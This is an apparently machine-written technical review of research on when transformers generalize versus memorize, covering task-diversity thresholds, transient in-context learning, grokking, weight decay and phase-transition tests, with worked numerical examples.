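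The evidence for the upper boundary is less direct. Gibson and colleagues measured how long the induction head lasted before the network's training loss fell below what counting pairs can achieve. A loss that low requires some memorization. This time grew roughly as 1/(7,000 − K)², where K is the number of chains. By that formula, it is four times as long with 4,000 chains as with 1,000, sixteen times as long with 5,500, and infinite at 7,000. A separate estimate of the limit, based on the share of chains that the networks memorized, was around 5,000. Both figures are extrapolations, and a network that hasn't memorized when training stops might do so later.

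The researchers built a reduced model containing only the recognition circuit to test whether memory could cause such a limit. The model's limit grew approximately exponentially with the length of the averaged code, up to about 100 numbers, which is the number of possible pairs. Removing one hidden layer from the decoder cut the limit by a factor of ten, but adding a layer to the encoder made almost no difference. This suggests that turning the code into the right probabilities is harder than telling the chains apart. Gibson and colleagues call memory the "likely" cause of the upper boundary, which is fair because the evidence is indirect and comes from a simplified model.

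The threshold that Nguyen and Reddy found corresponds to the lower boundary. The threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for regression is more like the upper one, because they asked whether further training would move a network toward memorizing or away from it. Researchers who attributed the threshold to speed may therefore have been studying a different boundary from those who attributed it to memory.

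### Simplicity and the time of reversal

Wurgaft and colleagues approached the question from the outside, without looking at circuits or weights. They treat a network's prediction as a weighted average of the memorizing and the generalizing predictor, and ask how the weights should change if training worked like an ideal statistician with a preference for simple explanations. The logarithm of the odds in favor of memorizing is

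η = γ·N^(1−α)·ΔL − ΔK

where N is the number of training steps. The weight of the memorizing predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)), which is one half when η = 0, 99.3% when η = 5 and 0.7% when η = −5.

The first term is the evidence from the data. ΔL is the generalizing predictor's average loss on the training tasks minus the memorizing predictor's, so it measures how much memorizing improves the predictions. It shrinks as tasks are added, because a long list of tasks covers the space of possible tasks almost as well as the full distribution does. If networks learned as ideal statisticians do, every training sequence would count fully and the evidence would grow in proportion to N. But networks learn less from later steps, since their loss typically falls as a power of training time, so the evidence grows as N^(1 − α), scaled by the factor γ. If α = 0.5, four times as many steps provide twice as much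 evidence.

The second term, ΔK, is the penalty for complexity. It equals log 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β), where K_M and K_G are the lengths in bits of the shortest programs for the memorizing and the generalizing predictor. Nobody can compute the shortest program exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues wrote each predictor in Python, compressed the code with four standard programs and used the size of the smallest file as the estimate. The memorizing predictor's file includes its table of tasks, so it grows with the number of tasks, while the generalizing predictor's file stays the same size. The exponent β sets how heavily a given network penalizes length.

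Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula's three free parameters, α, β and γ, to 11 training runs with different numbers of tasks, using networks saved at many points in each run. They repeated the fit for 72 combinations of problem, sequence length and network size. The problems were linear regression, a version of Nguyen and Reddy's labeling task, and a simpler task in which the network sees balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. For regression, the formula accounted for 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on average. Leaving out any of the three parameters made the fit clearly worse.

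In three versions of the labeling task, networks memorized small sets of items even though the compressed programs for memorizing and generalizing were about equally long. This suggests that a short Python program isn't always easy for a transformer to learn. To correct the complexity measure for these versions, the researchers multiplied the generalizing program's length by five.

The formula gives a time for the reversal, because the two predictors have equal weight when η = 0:

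N* = (ΔK / (γ·ΔL))^(1/(1−α))

With invented numbers, suppose that α = 0.5 and γ = 1, and that 64 tasks give a penalty of 10 and a loss advantage of 0.05. After 10,000 steps, the evidence is 100 × 0.05 = 5, so η = −5 and the network generalizes. After 40,000 steps, the evidence is 10 and the two predictors are level. After 90,000 steps, η = 5 and the network has memorized. Adding tasks raises the penalty and lowers the advantage:

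| Tasks | Penalty ΔK | Loss advantage ΔL | Steps until reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 0.05 | 40,000 |
| 128 | 15 | 0.04 | 140,625 |
| 256 | 22.5 | 0.03 | 562,500 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks makes the reversal come fourteen times later, even though the penalty only slightly more than doubles. From 64 to 128 tasks, the ratio of penalty to advantage rises from 200 to 375, or 1.9 times. Because later training steps provide less evidence than earlier ones, the time to reversal grows as this ratio raised to the power 1/(1 − α) = 2, so the reversal comes 3.5 times later. If every step counted equally, it would come only 1.9 times later.

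The urn experiments showed such a pattern. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks for 100,000 steps with up to 128 urns, but they needed 2 million steps to see a reversal with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. They also had to lower the learning rate gradually, and the last two reversals still strayed from the predicted curve.

The simplicity and memory explanations partly overlap. Networks with wider feed-forward layers memorized more readily, and the fitted β fell as the width increased, so a larger memory appears in the formula as a weaker penalty on complexity. However, the formula has no point at which memory is full. N* is finite as long as memorizing has any advantage, whereas the time measured by Gibson and colleagues becomes infinite at a specific number of tasks.

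The formula also does not easily account for the evidence for a race. When Gibson and colleagues slowed the learning of the induction head, both predictors kept the same loss and program length, yet the boundary moved. The formula could match this shift only with new values for its fitted parameters. It does not explain why networks with the same data and design split into two groups near a threshold, since it assigns them all the same odds. It describes the balance between two solutions but not how gradient descent reaches it, which Wurgaft and colleagues leave to future work.

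### The dispute about high task diversity

Raventós and colleagues concluded that above the task-diversity threshold, more training keeps bringing a network closer to ridge regression. Wurgaft and colleagues say they refute this. They trained networks on regression with 256 and 512 tasks, which were enough tasks for the networks to generalize through all 100,000 steps. The networks moved closer to ridge regression, but moved faster toward the memorizing predictor.

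Both observations can be true of the same network, because Raventós and colleagues looked at its distance to ridge regression, while Wurgaft and colleagues looked at a relative score that runs from 0 for generalizing to 1 for memorizing. Suppose ridge regression and the memorizing predictor are 10 units apart, and the network's distance to ridge regression falls from 8 to 5 while its distance to the memorizing predictor falls from 14 to 8. The network is now closer to both, but its relative score has risen from 0.2 to 0.35.

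The disagreement is about what would happen with much more training. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the distance to ridge regression to eventually start rising, as it did in their runs with 64 tasks. A rising score supports this prediction but doesn't show that a reversal occurred. Their networks were also small and saw at most 512 tasks in this comparison, while the threshold in the original experiment was above 16,000 tasks.

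*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* arrives at a similar tradeoff in a different way and raises the same question. Its two-layer transformers ended up memorizing when trained on 128 tasks or fewer, and close to ridge regression when trained on 362 or more. With 16 to 128 tasks, they first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it.

The paper explains this with a theorem about Bayesian statistics, in which the preferred solution has the lowest sum of n times its loss and log n times its complexity, where n is the number of training examples. The loss term grows faster with n, so an accurate but complex solution is eventually preferred to a simpler, less accurate one. Suppose memorizing lowers the loss by 0.01 and adds 20 units of complexity. The two solutions are then equally preferred when log(n)/n = 0.01/20, at about 20,000 examples.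 Halving the loss advantage slightly more than doubles this number, to about 43,000, whereas it would quadruple under the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues with α = 0.5.

The researchers also measure complexity differently. They make small random changes to a trained network's weights and measure how much its loss rises, rather than compressing a program. A solution counts as simple if its loss stays low under many such changes, because it then doesn't depend on exact values for many weights. This method measures the network itself, but it requires a trained network for each solution, so the paper predicts the direction of the effects but not their exact timing.

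The measurements partly agreed with the theory. Memorizing networks became more complex as the number of tasks increased, and their complexity passed that of ridge regression at about the number of tasks where transience began. But above 32 tasks, their complexity stopped rising, which the theory didn't predict. The networks may not have memorized the tasks completely.

According to the theorem, transformers should always stop using ridge regression eventually, but those trained on many tasks never stopped during training. The possible reasons listed in the paper include too little memory, too little training, a loss of the ability to learn, and gradient descent not following the theorem, but the paper doesn't settle on one.

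### Generalizing as unfinished memorization

All these accounts treat the general method and memorization as two separate solutions. Turnbull and Simon argue that in linear regression, the general method is an early stage of memorization. They analyzed kernel machines, which have fixed internal features and learn only how to combine them. These machines can't build new circuits, but they also generalize first and then memorize.

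The network generalizes before it memorizes because it learns the memorizing solution piece by piece, starting with the simplest terms. At first, it predicts from the average of the training tasks. Next, it learns to multiply each earlier input by its target, add up the products and use the sum to estimate the hidden coefficients. With many examples, this is close to ridge regression. Only later does it learn the more complicated terms, which pull the estimate toward the nearest training task. In one simulation with a network of fixed random features, the error on new tasks was lowest after roughly 100,000 to a million training sequences and began to rise after about 10 million.

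This explains why the stage before memorization is the correct general rule, which the other accounts mostly take for granted. The tasks came from a Gaussian distribution, which is completely described by its average and spread. A learner that has picked up only the average and spread of the training tasks therefore behaves as if any task from that Gaussian could occur, which is the assumption behind ridge regression. The later terms reflect finer details of the training set that depend on which tasks happened to be included.

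The early stage only approximates the general method. With L examples and d coefficients, it captures a fraction L/(L + d + 1) of that method, which is 64% for 16 examples and eight coefficients. The approximation improves with longer sequences.

The simplicity formula does not easily explain their transformer experiment, in which removing the finer statistics from a set of 256 tasks prevented memorization. A table of 256 tasks takes up about the same space with or without those statistics, so program length alone would not predict this result. The kernel theory doesn't rule out competition between circuits, though. The induction head and the recognition circuit in the Markov-chain transformers have different wiring, and slowing one of them moved the boundary. Linear regression is also a favorable case for the kernel theory, because its general method is close to a simple polynomial.

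### When the two strategies share parts

Transience first attracted wide attention in an image-labeling task rather than in regression. Wurgaft and colleagues credit Chan and colleagues with observing it in 2022 and a 2023 paper by Singh and others, *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, with popularizing it. That paper showed that transformers could learn to label images from examples in the input and then lose the ability with enough further training. This was surprising because researchers had tended to assume that networks keep the abilities they acquire.

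*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines the inside of a small network to find out what replaces in-context learning. The network was a two-layer transformer with attention heads but no feed-forward layers. Each sequence contained two labeled images of handwritten characters and a third image to label. One of the first two always showed the same character as the third, though usually in a different drawing. Each of the 12,800 characters kept the same label throughout training, so the network could either use the label of the matching example or remember the character's label.

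The researchers swapped the two labels in the sequence to tell which the network was doing. Suppose characters X and Y had labels 24 and 25 in training, but the test sequence shows X with 25 and Y with 24. When the third image is an X, a network that learns from the sequence answers 25, and one that relies on the labels stored in its weights answers 24. Early in training the network answered from the sequence, and later it answered from its weights.

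The later strategy combined recall with copying. The network used its weights to decide which of the two labels belonged to the third image, then copied that label from wherever it appeared in the sequence. It therefore did poorly when the correct label was missing from the sequence.

In both strategies, the heads in the second layer copy a label to the output, but the first layer behaves differently. During in-context learning, its heads attend to the previous position, which links each label to the image before it. Later, they attend to their own position, and the second layer selects a label by its identity rather than by the image before it.

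To confirm this, Singh and colleagues combined layers from different points in training. They put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, which made little difference to the strategy used by versions from after the first stretch of training. When they instead froze the first layer at some point and let training continue, the strategy stayed the same.

Because of these shared parts, the strategy that eventually dominates also helps the other one emerge. When the researchers changed the labels from sequence to sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, a network trained from scratch made almost no progress for a long time. A network that started with the second layer of one already trained on fixed labels learned quickly. In-context learning therefore emerged more easily from data that also allowed another solution.

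This help depends on timing. The researchers trained another network on sequences that only the weight-based strategy could solve. Its second layer helped in-context learning if they took it after about 10 to 32 million sequences, but not earlier or later. When they switched the network to the ordinary data after the weight-based strategy had fully formed, in-context learning didn't appear. As in the race between Nguyen and Reddy's sub-circuits, in-context learning has to come first, or it doesn't develop. But the assumption that the two circuits are independent doesn't hold for this network.

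### How to make in-context learning last

Singh and colleagues condensed these findings into a small mathematical model. Apart from a term for the competition over the first layer, its loss is

(loss of in-context learning + μ) × (loss of the weight-based strategy)

Each strategy has one part of its own and shares two parts with the other. The weight-based strategy's own part is eight times as large as the other's, so it takes longer to learn. If μ is above zero, perfect in-context learning still leaves some loss, and the slower weight-based strategy eventually replaces it. If μ is zero, either strategy can bring the product to zero, so the model learns the faster one and keeps it.

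In-context learning had a handicap of this kind in the image task. It had to match two different drawings of the same character, while the other strategy matched a drawing with a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed the handicap by showing exactly the same drawing in the example and in the question. They kept everything else the same, including the 20 drawings per character and the fixed labels, so the network could still have memorized. In-context learning then emerged and lasted until the end of training.

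They repeated this with 12-layer transformers that had feed-forward layers and saw eight examples per sequence. By the end of training, in-context learning had begun to fade when the drawings were different but showed no sign of fading when they were identical. This supports the idea for a larger network, but fading takes much longer at that size, so in-context learning might still fade with identical drawings if training continued.

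The simplicity formula predicts the same result. If memorizing doesn't give a lower loss, ΔL is zero, and no amount of training produces evidence for memorizing.

Nguyen and Reddy's task fits this pattern too. Its sequences always contained an exact copy of the last item, and in-context learning lasted unless the attention head had a heavier weight penalty than the feed-forward network. With such a penalty, in-context learning faded for a different reason. Once the head works, it removes most of the error, which slows memorization by a factor of e^w, or about 150 for w = 5. But memorization continues, and as it progresses, the head does less to lower the loss. The penalty on the head's weights stays the same, so training gradually shrinks them until the head no longer works. A network can therefore lose a general method that was at least as accurate as memorizing.

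A network that stops generalizing may not lose its general method completely. *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) reports that a three-block transformer trained on in-context regression stored its memorized tasks in weight directions with low Fisher information, meaning that changes along them had little effect on the network's output. When the researchers removed the memorized information after the network had stopped generalizing, they closed about half of the gap between its performance on new tasks and its earlier best.

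## When does a larger dataset turn memorization into an algorithm?

When a network trains on a single task, such as addition modulo 113, it can memorize only individual cases. The number of training cases then largely determines whether it replaces them with a general rule. A small transformer trained with weight decay can learn this rule from 1,500 to 2,000 of the 12,769 possible sums, but this close to the minimum it may need millions of passes through the data. In runs of more typical length, it needs closer to 30% of the sums. The best-tested explanation is that weight decay penalizes a rule less than a long list of stored cases, but some networks switch from memorizing to a rule without weight decay.

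### The first report of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) were the first to report that a network can start to generalize long after it has fitted its training data. They trained two-layer transformers to fill in the missing entries of tables such as division modulo 97 or the composition of two permutations of five objects. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4.

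The best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" used half of the division table for training and no weight decay. The transformer fitted these entries almost perfectly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose for 100,000 steps and became nearly perfect only after close to a million.

With less training data, networks took longer to learn the rule but learned it just as accurately. For permutations, when the training set contained 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point raised the median time to reach 99% accuracy on unseen entries by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes learning take five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training entries stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, accuracy on the training entries and accuracy on unseen entries rose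 closer together in time.

More data did not help with every operation. The transformer never learned x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 within 100,000 steps, even from 95% of the table. Operations that give the same result when x and y are swapped tended to need less data than similar ones that don't. Power and colleagues also compared several training methods. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others.

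### How the network adds

A year later, Nanda and colleagues traced how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113 by adding angles. It takes four steps:

1. The embedding, a table that turns each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number called a frequency.
2. The attention heads and the feed-forward layer multiply these values to get the cosine and sine of the sum: cos w(a + b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb, and sin w(a + b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb.
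3. The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer c: cos w(a + b − c) = cos w(a + b) · cos wc + sin w(a + b) · sin wc.
4. The network adds up these scores over several frequencies and gives the answer with the highest total.

In 3 + 2 modulo 4 with k = 1, for example, each unit is a quarter turn. The number 3 is at 270°, where the cosine is 0 and the sine is −1. The number 2 is at 180°, where the cosine is −1 and the sine is 0. The second step gives a cosine of 0 × (−1) − (−1) × 0 = 0 and a sine of (−1) × (−1) + 0 × 0 = 1, which is the point at 90°. The candidates 0, 1, 2 and 3 then score 0, 1, 0 and −1, so candidate 1 is the answer.

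The main network in the study used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The sum 110 + 5 shows why it needs more than one. The correct answer, 2, scores 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 10 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, the wrong answer's total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the correct answer. Four other networks with different random starting weights used the same method with three or four frequencies each.

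Nanda and colleagues then used this knowledge to track the circuit during training. They repeatedly measured the loss with only the five frequencies left in the network's output, which shows how well the circuit works alone. They also measured the loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed, which shows how well the network performs by memorization.

Training had three stages. In the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorized the pairs and did not use the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the circuit formed and the network relied less and less on memory, but the loss on unseen pairs stayed flat. Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution, and accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only then, thousands of passes after the circuit began to form.

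### Why more cases favor the rule

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives a reason why training kept changing the network in that experiment after it already answered every training pair correctly. Even at 100% accuracy, raising the correct answer's score further above the others lowers the loss. Larger weights achieve this, but weight decay penalizes them. The paper calls a circuit more efficient if it produces the same scores with smaller weights. Shifting weight to it from a less efficient circuit lowers the total loss.

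The delay also requires the network to learn the efficient circuit more slowly than the memorizing one. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two lookup tables, a general one that was right on all cases and another that was right only on the training cases. When the general table was more efficient but slower to learn, the simulation produced grokking. When the network learned both tables at the same speed, it generalized immediately, and when the general table was less efficient, it never generalized.

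More training data makes a memorizing circuit less efficient because it needs larger weights to store each new case. A circuit that implements a general rule can stay as it is if the rule already gives the right answer for the new cases. There should therefore be a critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a memorizing circuit needs squared weights of 0.02 per training case to reach a certain score, and that the rule needs 30 in total:

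| Training cases | Squared weights for memorizing | Squared weights for the rule | Cheaper solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 30 | Memorizing |
| 1,500 | 30 | 30 | Equal |
| 3,000 | 60 | 30 | Rule |

The critical size is 30/0.02 = 1,500 cases. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty for both solutions, so the two penalties are still equal at 1,500 cases. The theory therefore predicts that the critical size depends on whether there is any weight decay but not on how much.

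Varma and colleagues checked the premise on addition modulo 113. They trained some networks on random answers, which can only be memorized. They trained others on large sets of correct answers and kept those whose scores came mainly from the cosine terms, so that the networks relied almost entirely on the rule. As the number of cases grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach the same score, while the others did not. However, the memorizing networks varied widely in efficiency, and some were more efficient than the rule.

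### What happens near the critical size

The theory predicts that a network that has already learned the rule will lose it if it continues training on too few cases. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained transformers on all 12,769 sums until the networks generalized perfectly, then continued training them on subsets of seven sizes, from 390 to 1,494 sums, with ten networks for each size. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the other sums fell to almost zero, while accuracy on the subset stayed at 100%. With subsets of about 800 to 1,000 sums, some networks ended up at around 70% on the other sums.

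The subset contained only sums from the earlier training, so the networks did not lose the rule by training on new material, which often makes neural networks forget old abilities. The rule also still answered every sum in the subset correctly. As predicted, the transition came at almost the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay. Ungrokking also occurred on other arithmetic and permutation tasks. Ungrokking is the best evidence for the efficiency argument, because the idea that a network only needs enough data to discover the rule does not explain why it would lose a rule it already has.

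The second prediction was that a network trained on a dataset close to the critical size might settle on a mixture of the two circuits and generalize only partly. The theory allows this but doesn't require it. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks from scratch, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums. At least six clearly ended with partial generalization. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes before they generalized fully. One network trained on 1,532 sums rose to about 55% accuracy after 8 million passes, stayed there for another 10 million, and then reached 100%.

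Six cases out of 200 show that partial generalization can happen, but not that it is a stable end point. Varma and colleagues expect that many of these networks would have generalized fully with more training. They also found that the critical size depends on the network's starting point. A network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 sums, while networks that started with the rule kept that accuracy with half as many or fewer. They call the critical size "an oversimplified concept" because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

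### Grokking without weight decay

The efficiency argument depends on weight decay, but Power and colleagues used none in their division run. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent alone may weakly favor efficient circuits, and that weight decay adds to this effect. That would explain why grokking is slower without weight decay, but they didn't test the idea.

When a network is trained with weight decay, the decay seems to control how long the network takes to switch from memorization to a general algorithm. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) derives a delay proportional to log(V₁/V₂)/(ηλ), where V₁ and V₂ are the squared weights before and after the switch, η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. With ηλ = 0.001 and the measured ratios of 7.5 to 28.5, the formula gives roughly 2,000 to 3,300 steps, up to a constant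 factor. Across 293 runs, the delay was inversely proportional to both η and λ, as in the formula. *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) also found that the delay in modular addition followed the scaling predicted from the learning rate and weight decay. These results are about the timing of the switch and don't show that weight decay is its only possible cause.

Another explanation is the size of the initial weights. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) argue that a network can reach a low training loss with weights of almost any large size, but a low test loss only within a narrower range. If the weights start out too large, the network fits the training data first and has to shrink them before it generalizes. By controlling the size of the weights, they produced grokking with images, language and molecules and removed it from algorithmic tasks. *Grokking vs. Learning*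 (2025) reports that multiplying the starting weights by a constant made the delay appear or disappear with the same data, network and regularization. This account explains better than efficiency alone why the same dataset can produce a long delay in one network and none in another. It still requires something to shrink the weights, usually weight decay.

*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) cautions that grokking occurs mainly on small algorithmic datasets and that attempts to observe its standard form in realistic settings had failed. Researchers can delay generalization by enlarging the starting weights, but this doesn't answer the objection because ordinary training avoids such large weights.

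Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, explain why weight decay often seems necessary when it isn't. After a network has fitted its training data, most of each update scales up all the scores, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. Eventually the correct answer's score exceeds the others by so much that the computer rounds away their terms in the softmax sum. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this happens at a gap of about 17, because adding e⁻¹⁷ to 1 gives exactly 1. The computed loss is then exactly zero, and so is the gradient for the correct answer's score.

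They tested this by replacing the exponential function in the loss with one that grows more slowly. Feed-forward networks trained without weight decay on 40% of the sums modulo 113 had previously stayed at chance on unseen sums. With the new function, these networks grokked, even though their weights grew substantially. When the researchers instead removed the part of each update that only scales the scores, networks generalized without the long delay.

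The rounding account also explains why a network can learn the rule without weight decay when it has more training cases. A network fits a small dataset easily and reaches the rounding limit before it has learned any of the rule, but with more cases it starts to generalize before reaching that limit. The account explains less well why further training favors the rule once rounding no longer stops the network from learning it.

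The total size of a network's weights doesn't have to fall when it generalizes. This doesn't contradict the efficiency argument, which compares how much score two circuits get from weights of the same total size. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) gives another example, in which a network trained with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights, instead of their squares, generalized on modular addition while the sum of its squared weights rose.

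*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, October 2026) presents a theory of grokking that involves no rounding errors and needs no weight decay. It analyzes a model that must classify examples as +1 or −1. One input feature always has the correct sign but has a very small strength, ε. The other d features are noise, but because the number of examples, n, is limited, some of them match the labels by chance. The model's weight on the real feature is a product of two numbers, u and v. When both are small, each gets only a weak training signal, so the product grows slowly, and the model fits the noise before it learns the real feature.

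With fewer examples than noise features, the model can fit every label using the noise alone. It then has no error left from which to learn the real feature, and it stays at chance on new examples. When the number of examples n exceeds the number of noise features d, some error always remains, and the model learns the real feature in a time of roughly 1/(ε(1 − d/n)). For 400 examples, 360 noise features and ε = 0.01, that is 1/(0.01 × 0.1) = 1,000 units of time. This data threshold is unrelated to the difficulty of storing cases. Memorization and learning competed in a similar way in Nguyen and Reddy's labeling experiments, where memorization could use up the error that the attention head needed in order to learn.

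Weight decay can even prevent generalization in this model. It reduces the final contribution of the real feature from 1 to 1 − λ/(ε(1 − d/n)), or to zero if this is negative. In the example, λ = 0.0005 halves the contribution and λ = 0.001 removes it. The model is far simpler than a transformer and is given the real feature in its input, so it can't show how a network builds an algorithm. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already produced grokking by adding irrelevant dimensions to algorithmic data, and had seen it in linear regression and other methods that aren't neural networks. Delayed generalization therefore doesn't always require competition between complicated circuits.

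### Is there a sharp boundary?

Researchers often call grokking a phase transition, like the freezing of water. A steep curve for one table size isn't enough to show this, because a gradual change can also look steep. Physicists tell the two apart by enlarging the system. At a true transition, the change gets sharper at a fixed point as the system grows, and the fluctuations around that point keep increasing.

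*Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, March 2026) applied this test to addition modulo a prime p, treating p as the size of the system and varying the fraction of the addition table used for training. The first set of experiments trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes and ten fractions. A second set looked more closely at the transition with six primes from 149 to 397.

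The measure m describes each network's internal activity on unseen sums instead of its accuracy. It is the natural logarithm of a ratio: the variation in the activity's five strongest directions divided by the variation in all the others. An even split gives 0, and a split of 90% to 10% gives about 2.2. Networks that have learned the rule should score high, because each frequency needs only two directions, one for the cosine and one for the sine.

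To locate a boundary, Bi and colleagues computed U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²), where the brackets are averages over the 50 networks. If all networks have the same m, U is 2/3. If half have m = 0 and half have m = 2, U is 1/3. At a true transition, the curves of U for different primes should cross at about the same training fraction. They crossed near 39% of the table in the first set and near 42% in the second.

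The results are consistent with a transition. The change sharpened for larger primes, the crossings didn't drift with p and persisted in closer measurements, and the peak fluctuations didn't level off. The opposite of any of these results would have counted against a transition. A formula in which the peak fluctuations keep growing with p fitted clearly better than one in which they level off, and the closer measurements strengthened this result. However, the researchers compared only these two formulas, and they couldn't determine whether the internal activity changes by a jump or continuously.

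Varma and colleagues' networks generalized from as little as 12% of the table, so the boundary near 40% isn't their critical dataset size. Training length probably accounts for part of the gap. Bi and colleagues stopped training after 40,000 steps of up to 512 sums each. At 40% of the table, that is about 2,300 passes through the data for the prime 149 and only 325 for 397, whereas some of Varma's networks trained for more than ten million passes. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) also reports that none of 16 networks grokked within its training budget on 25% of the table modulo 113. A boundary measured after a fixed number of steps may therefore separate datasets that networks learn quickly from those they learn slowly, rather than datasets that favor the rule from those that favor memorizing. Network size can also matter, and *How Large Must a Model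 Be to Grok?* (2026) examines its effect.

### When more data slows generalization

Once a dataset is large enough for a network to generalize, more data usually makes it generalize faster. *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (So, Lee and No, 2026) found an exception in a task from genetics. A transformer reads two strings of five DNA letters and must produce a 6 × 6 table that scores how well their beginnings match. Apart from the borders, each entry is the largest of three numbers: the entry above and to the left, plus 5 if the letters for that row and column match or minus 4 if they don't; the entry above minus 5; and the entry to the left minus 5. An answer counts as correct only if the whole table is right.

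The training sets ranged from 200 to 100,000 of the roughly one million possible pairs of strings. The critical size is the smallest at which any run reaches a chosen accuracy on new pairs, and the best size is the one at which runs reach it in the fewest updates on average. The best size lay in the middle of the range, and with more data than that, the transformer took longer to reach the same accuracy. For three-digit multiplication, by contrast, learning got faster with more data until its speed leveled off.

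The slowdown is measured in updates, each of which used 160 examples. After 10,000 updates, a network has seen each example 320 times in a dataset of 5,000 but only 16 times in a dataset of 100,000. When So and colleagues counted passes through the data instead, networks trained on larger datasets needed fewer passes. The result is therefore a reason to consider dataset size when computing time is limited, but it doesn't mean that more data leads to a worse final network. The averages also leave out runs that never reached the chosen accuracy.

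To see how much the transformer was memorizing, they added four random bits to each answer, which it could only memorize. With small datasets, it learned the table and the random bits at similar speeds. With large ones, it learned the much longer table before the four bits, so it must have been using a rule to fit the training data. Learning the bits took longer as the dataset grew. Early on, accuracy on the training tables was roughly the sum of accuracy on new tables and accuracy on the random bits. The transformer began to generalize while it was still memorizing, unlike the network that added modulo 113, which had memorized all its training pairs first.

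A second set of experiments suggests why large datasets can slow the learning of a rule. In the cellular automaton called Rule 90, each cell in a row of zeros and ones becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors was 1. In balanced data, one neighbor alone gives no information about the result. But if the right neighbor happens to be 1 in 60% of a small sample, the new cell has the opposite value of the left neighbor 60% of the time. This accidental pattern gives the network something easy to learn first, but such patterns fade as the sample grows.

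So and colleagues made the pattern stronger by training only on starting rows in which 13 to 15 of the 20 cells were 1. With large datasets, the transformer then learned Rule 90 in far fewer updates, even though they tested it on ordinary rows. In another comparison with 2,000 examples, the transformer fit the training data more slowly on average when they removed the one-neighbor patterns from the first step. Both changes also altered other properties of the data, and the researchers haven't measured such patterns in the DNA task. Still, the result agrees with the labeling and Markov-chain experiments, where small regularities in the data helped the general circuit begin to form.

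### Counting cases and counting tasks

The critical dataset size and the task-diversity threshold both mark a point at which the network has more to store than memorizing can easily handle. But they count different things, and neither number can be converted into the other:

| | Critical dataset size | Task-diversity threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers count | Different cases of one task | Different tasks |
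| What a memorizing network stores | The answer to each case | The details of each task |
| Test of generalization | New cases of the same task | New tasks |
| Which solution fits the training data better | Both can fit it perfectly | Memorizing |

More data can therefore have opposite effects. Training on more sums pushes a network toward the rule for addition, but training on more sequences from the same few thousand regression tasks pushed the network in Raventós et al. toward memorizing those tasks.

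Longer training can also favor either the general algorithm or memorization, depending on the task. In modular addition, the rule answers every training case correctly, so a network can replace its stored answers with the rule without losing training accuracy, and weight decay can determine which solution it ends up with. In noisy regression, a network that has learned the general method can still lower its training loss by going back to memorizing.

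The same difference may explain why stronger weight decay lowered the task-diversity threshold in regression but hardly moved the critical size for addition. In regression, the penalty on large weights is weighed against the accuracy gained by memorizing, so its strength affects the outcome. In the addition task, the two solutions differ only in the size of their weights, and stronger weight decay increases the penalty on both by the same factor.

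## Do frequency, repetition and variation among examples matter too?

Yes, two datasets with the same number of tasks and cases can lead a network to different solutions, depending on how often each item occurs, whether it recurs within one input, and how much its examples differ. But none of these properties favors the general method in every setting. Repeating examples, for instance, can damage copying circuits in language models, but it lets small transformers learn arithmetic they otherwise fail to learn.

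### Clusters and rare items

By 2022, large language models could learn from examples in their input, although nobody had trained them specifically for this. Chan and colleagues suspected that the statistics of language were partly responsible. Words come in clusters, which researchers call burstiness. For example, a rare name that appears once in a text is likely to appear there again. A few words are very common and most are rare, and many words change meaning with context. Chan and colleagues added these properties one at a time to their image-labeling task, in which a transformer receives eight labeled characters and must label a ninth.

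In a bursty training sequence, three of the eight examples showed the same character as the ninth image. Another three all showed a second character, so the network couldn't just choose the most common label. The other training sequences contained random characters. Each character kept its label throughout training, so the network could always answer from its weights, but in a bursty sequence it could also copy the label from a matching example. A larger share of bursty sequences strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning.

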